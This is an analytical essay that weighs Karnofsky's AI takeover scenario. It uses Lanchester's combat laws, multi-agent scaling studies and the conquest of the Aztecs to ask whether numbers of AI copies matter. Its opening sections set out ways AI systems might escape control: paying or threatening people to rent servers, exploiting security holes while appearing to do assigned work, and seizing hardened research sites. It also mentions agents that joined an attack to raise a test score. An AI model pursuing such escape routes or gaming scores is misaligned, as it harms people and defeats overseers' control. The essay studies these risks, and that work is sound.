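Karnofsky asks readers to assume that AI systems would coordinate against us and leaves the question of motive for later posts. He also relies on this assumption to answer the objection that rival companies and governments, each with its own AI, would keep one another in check. He replies that such a balance gives no protection if the AI systems share goals that conflict with ours and are willing to cooperate. That is true, but if half of the 300 million AI systems sided with their owners, the other half would face 150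 million equally capable systems as well as 8 billion people.

People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this would make an attack harder but describes several ways around it. AI systems could persuade, pay or threaten people to rent servers and buy property for them, so that an "AI headquarters" would officially belong to humans. They could exploit security holes in a company's servers and appear to still be doing their assigned work. If they already operated military drones, they might defend territory or make a deal with a government. He calls these examples speculative and says his worry doesn't depend on any one of them.

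He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time. He notes that people in civil wars and revolutions can quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also joined an attack quickly, although they seem to have been trying to get a better test score rather than gain power.

### Whether the argument needs so many copies

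One reply to Karnofsky sets his scenario in the politics of 2036. It accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but doubts that it would require hundreds of millions of copies, or that anyone could use so many.

Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 calculations, which would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Prices will have fallen by 2036, but according to the reply, a government is still likely to pay much of the cost, because rival states would see the technology as a threat to their survival. States might use it for weapons, mines and surveillance before science. A company that did assign millions of copies to research would still have to manufacture its inventions, test them and get regulators' approval. Nobody has experience managing several hundred million new workers who arrive within a year.

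These delays matter most for the premise that the AI population quickly earns enough to expand, and less for an attack on computer systems, which needs no factory or clinical trial.

The reply also suggests an easier way for AI systems to get secure hardware. States in such a race might build research sites that could survive missile strikes and cyberattacks, with their own power supplies and isolated staff. Even a few thousand AI systems that gained control of one of these sites would already have a headquarters. The danger would then come from their position and their ability to take control of the site, so estimates of the total number of copies would be of little use in judging it.

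### Lanchester's laws of combat

Military analysts have a formal way to weigh numbers against quality. During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described combat with pairs of equations. Let R and G be the numbers of fighters in a red army and a green army, and let r and g be the fighting quality of each soldier. If every soldier can see and shoot at any opponent, each army's losses depend on how many opponents are shooting at it:

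dR/dt = −gG

dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that gG² − rR² stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law, in which an army's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If red soldiers are half as good as green ones, the red army needs about 1.41 (√2) times as many soldiers to be equally strong.

If soldiers instead fight in single combat, an army's extra soldiers have to wait their turn. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) shows that gG − rR then stays constant, where G and R are the sizes of the two armies and g and r are the quality of their soldiers. Under this linear law, an army's strength is its quality multiplied by its numbers, so an army with half the quality needs twice as many soldiers to match its opponent.

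| Quality of a red soldier relative to a green one | Red soldiers needed to match 1,000 green, square law | Red soldiers needed to match 1,000 green, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 1,414 | 2,000 |
| One tenth | 3,162 | 10,000 |
| One hundredth | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The two laws can predict different results for the same armies. If 2,000 red soldiers fight 1,000 green soldiers and are each half as effective, the square law predicts that the red army wins with 1,414 survivors, while the linear law predicts that the armies destroy each other. *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008) explains that, under the square law, an army facing twice its own numbers must be four times as effective to hold out.

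*Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) associates the linear law with ancient warfare and the square law with modern armies that can aim or concentrate their fire. The linear law also describes artillery fire at targets the gunners can't see, according to *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025). In a mixed case, attackers fire into a general area while hidden defenders aim at them. This favours a small defending force, because random shelling of a wood hits fewer people if fewer are hiding there.

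Tests against real battles have had mixed results. *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) reviews several of them. In 1954, Engel found that the square law matched the daily number of American troops during the battle of Iwo Jima. In a 2022 reanalysis, the square law accounted for 99% of the variation in the data, compared with 90% for the linear law and 94% for a logarithmic law, in which an army's losses depend on its own size. Several laws can therefore fit a single battle in which numbers change smoothly. The basic laws failed to match the daily casualties at Kursk, where German and Soviet armies fought in 1943, even when the battle was divided into phases.

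Under both laws, Karnofsky's figures give people the advantage at first. To match 8 billion people, 300 million AI copies would each need about 27 times human quality under the linear law and about 710 times under the square law. These figures aren't forecasts, since most people would never take part in a fight. But under either law, AI systems would have a numerical advantage only once they outnumbered the people who oppose them.

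Lanchester's equations describe two armies that wear each other down, but conflicts involving software seldom work that way. Unlike a dead soldier, a stopped instance can return, so destroying copies achieves little unless someone also takes away the hardware. Analysts can add reinforcements to the equations, but the result then depends heavily on how fast each side replaces its losses. Closing one account may also stop thousands of agents at once. If one of 10,000 agents discovers a password, the others can use it immediately, and neither of Lanchester's laws accounts for that advantage.

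### What extra agents add to intellectual work

Experiments with groups of AI agents are better evidence about intellectual work than equations for battles. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave agents six hours to reproduce the behaviour of existing software from scratch, without internet access. The tasks were the five hardest of a benchmark's 200. All agents ran the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and received the same instructions. No central agent assigned the work. Instead, each agent chose a piece, told the others, tested its code and merged it into a shared project.

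One agent's program passed 19.3% of the tests on average, compared with 20.7% for eight agents, 26.5% for 32 and 28.8% for 128. The team also tried 1,024 agents on one of the five programs, a document converter called pandoc. Its pass rate rose from 33.9% with one agent to 50.9% with 128 and 55.1% with 1,024.

This is the roughly logarithmic growth that Crawley and Tanaka cite, although the gain from each doubling shrank on pandoc. The first seven doublings in the number of agents added an average of 2.4 percentage points each, and the last three added an average of 1.4. If every further doubling also added 1.4 points, passing all the tests would take about 7 trillion agents. The pattern can't be expected to continue that far, but the estimate illustrates how many agents it could take to make up for lesser ability on a task like this.

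More agents also saved time. On pandoc, 128 agents had passed the 30% mark when the team checked after 30 minutes. With 32 agents it took 60 minutes, and with eight it took 90, so going from eight agents to 128 cut the time to about a third. The single agent hadn't reached the mark after two hours.

Crawley and Tanaka also cite research by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues in which coordinated teams of agents again did better than a single agent, this time at exploiting software flaws unknown to the software's makers. That task is closer to Karnofsky's scenario than rebuilding a document converter is, because AI systems trying to secure hardware may have to break into it.

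The larger groups in the pandoc test used more compute in total, since every agent worked for up to six hours. When hardware is the limit, however, running more agents means each can do less work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on the same budget, across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure.

On average, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, where agents could examine news, company filings and business operations separately, the best team structure improved the score by 80.8%. In a planning game based on crafting objects, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object, but the teams split these simple steps into separate jobs and used up their budget on messages.

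Kim and colleagues found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. The version published in 2026, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of teamwork in 94% of cases on two further benchmarks. It presents the threshold as a practical rule, not a universal law. The rule fits the pandoc result, where a single agent scored 34% and teams helped, although the two projects measure success differently.

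Large groups of agents lose time waiting in queues as well as communicating. In *CompoundingKernel* (2026), over a thousand agent sessions submitted programs for testing on shared GPUs. Early on, agents had reserved every GPU and about five more requests were waiting for each one, yet the GPUs were busy only 13% of the time because agents held them while doing other work, such as preparing their code. After a restart that fixed this and several other problems, the system evaluated 3.6 times as many programs per hour on the same GPUs. More agents would probably have lengthened the queue, though the developers haven't tested this by varying the number of agents.

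Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two models working together on code did worse than one alone. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists repeated work, lack of variety and rising coordination overhead among the explanations earlier research gives for the limits of larger groups.

### What the run with 10,000 agents can show

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations is the largest published example, and it seems to contradict the finding that teams of agents soon stop being useful. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), staff divided the agents into groups and gave different groups different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof and others for a disproof. Agents could exchange messages only within their group.

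Nearly 100 agents first solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later it used its coding system, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that produced the proposed Navier–Stokes solution had about 10,000 agents and received ideas from other groups in this way.

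The whole effort on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output, or roughly 48,000 tokens (the length of a short novel) per message. The agents apparently spent most of their effort on their own work, so communication may have taken much less effort than it did in the crafting game.

We can't tell from this how much the numbers contributed. OpenAI didn't report giving the same problem to 100 agents, or to one agent with the same total compute. It used a model that it calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and replaced it with an improved version during the run. OpenAI's mathematicians also directed the agents, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. OpenAI's success rate on a set of open mathematics problems rises roughly with the logarithm of compute, but as Crawley and Tanaka point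 out, the company doesn't state whether the added compute came from more agents or from each agent working longer.

The price was in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). An AI developer can afford that for a famous problem, but a population of agents that had to pay for its own servers could rarely spend so much on a single attempt.

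### What changes when the workers are copies

Copies of one model can share discoveries more easily than people can, because they write in the same style, use the same tools and can read one another's notes within seconds. *AgentFugue* (2026) tested groups of one to eight copies of a model on 100 difficult web-search questions, with the copies posting their findings to a shared hub. As the group grew, each copy made fewer searches because it could use what others had found. The average accuracy of individual copies rose quickly at first and levelled off at about five copies, but the group's combined answer kept improving up to eight.

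Identical agents can also divide up work among themselves. When Zhan and colleagues had 1,024 agents work on pandoc, some came to specialise in merging other agents' code without being told to. An agent with finished work would contact several of these specialists, choose the first to accept and cancel the other requests.

Sharing a model doesn't guarantee cooperation, though. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* told agents to maximise their group's revenue in a setting where they lost nothing by helping each other. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. Several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing helped those models, which suggests that the problem was willingness rather than skill. Karnofsky's premise that AI systems would coordinate therefore needs its own evidence, even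 if each system is very able.

The biggest weakness of copies is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose 1,000 agents each estimate how long a repair will take, and a project manager averages their answers. If their errors are independent, the average is far more accurate than one estimate. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, then n agents are worth only this many independent ones:

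n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2 between their errors, the 1,000 agents are equivalent to about five independent ones. A million would also be equivalent to about five, because the errors they share don't average out.

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found this kind of overlap by comparing agents' written reasoning. The reasoning grew more alike as the number of agents increased, and groups with varied instructions did better than groups with uniform ones. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that five agents with the same model, instructions and sources may offer less variety than two with different models and independent evidence. It puts the efficient group size at five to ten agents with the best communication method it compared, but at only one when agents debate in ordinary text.

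Copies can still catch one another's errors when they check different things. In one of the software tasks, several agents had approved some code before another found a case where it failed. The others withdrew their approval, and the author fixed the fault. Errors in code are relatively easy to catch because an agent can run it and see what happens. A belief about how people will react to a threat is harder to test.

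One fault could also disable every copy. Suppose each of 1,000 systems has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If they fail independently, about ten fail each day, and the chance of losing all of them at once is practically zero. If the failures come from a flaw in the model they share, the average loss is the same, but all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100. A defender who finds a message that makes one copy stop working could send it to all the others. Giving copies different instructions and tools might protect some of them, but it would also make them less alike and perhaps harder to coordinate.

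### How far numbers depend on ability

Karnofsky separates numbers from ability by holding AI ability at the human level and letting the population grow. This works as a thought experiment, and it corrects the idea that only a superintelligence could be dangerous. In practice, numbers and ability are hard to separate, because AI systems can't become numerous without being capable.

Operators run millions of instances of a model only if it is good enough to sell. An AI population outside its developers' control depends even more on ability, since it has to find hardware, get past identity checks and avoid detection. If every copy fails the same identity check, having more copies doesn't help the population get a server. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, more capable agents also have a lower critical population size.

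An operator may also have to choose between numbers and ability. With a fixed amount of memory, it can run a few agents on a large model or many on a small one. The small model may be the better choice for sorting millions of simple documents, but extra copies of it won't help prove a theorem if it can't even begin the proof.

Many hard problems lie between those extremes. Suppose each agent independently has a one in 10,000 chance of solving a problem, and a computer can recognise a correct solution. The chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds is then 63%. If weaker agents each have a one in a million chance, the chance that at least one of 10,000 succeeds is only 1%, and it takes a million agents to reach 63%. Numbers can therefore make up for lesser ability when the weaker agents have some chance of success, their attempts differ, and answers are easy to check. If answers are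 hard to check, it is hard to find the correct one among thousands of wrong ones.

The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire shows how a small force can use ability to gain numbers. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, in a region with millions of inhabitants. His men had steel weapons, horses and guns, but in 1520 the Aztecs still drove them out of the capital, Tenochtitlan, and killed hundreds of them.

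Cortés returned the next year with tens of thousands of Indigenous allies, above all from Tlaxcala, a long-standing enemy of the Aztecs. Meanwhile, smallpox from Europe had killed many of the city's defenders. The city fell after a siege of about three months. Most of the people fighting on Cortés's side were by then local, so his army was no longer clearly the smaller one.

The conquest bears on the objection that AI systems would be too few to win, though it is a poor model for an AI takeover in some respects, since no AI system brings an equivalent of smallpox by arriving. The Spaniards themselves didn't have to outnumber the Aztecs, just as an initially smaller group of modern humans can displace a larger Neanderthal population in the cultural models. They needed interpreters, enough negotiating skill to find allies, and local rivals who already wanted to fight. Karnofsky's AI systems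 would likewise depend on people who expected to gain from helping them. The Tlaxcalans kept some privileges after the war, but they too ended up under Spanish rule.
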